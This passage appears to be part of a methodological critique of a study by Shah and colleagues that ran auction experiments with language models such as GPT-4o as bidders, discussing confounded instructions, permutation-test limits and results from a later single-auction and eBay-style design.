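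Another of their results is better supported. Bids rose with the value of the prize in every format, with a rank correlation of about 0.67. Each bidder received a new random value in every round, so this is a comparison within experiments, and differences between experiments can't easily produce the correlation.

The appendix also compares repeated auctions with single ones. Bidders sometimes bid more than the prize was worth to them in the repeated auctions, but this almost disappeared when they played only one round. Shah and colleagues conclude that attempts to be strategic over many rounds were a key cause. But they also changed the instructions, telling bidders in the repeated auctions to explore many strategies, "including possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes", and asking those in the single auctions only for the highest expected profit. The invitation to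 take risks could explain the high bids even if repetition had no effect.

Testing whether bidders improved from early to late rounds would require calculating a single early-to-late change for each experiment. With five experiments in a format, the smallest two-sided p-value a permutation test on these changes could give is 0.063, however many bids each experiment contained.

A later version of the paper mostly avoids the problem by using single auctions as its main design. Each bidder submits one sealed bid with no history, so bids for independently drawn prizes can be treated as separate runs. In one comparison, GPT-4o's average underbidding in second-price auctions fell by 47% when the prompt described the auction as a price clock that rises until bidders drop out (p < 0.00001, with 300 bids under the standard description alone).

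For auctions with several bidding periods, modelled on eBay, the later version uses one number per auction, the last period in which the winner raised her bid. This was the final scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed closing time, but in only 2 of 30 when late bids extended the auction. A U-test that treated each of the 60 auctions as one observation gave a p-value of 0.0002.
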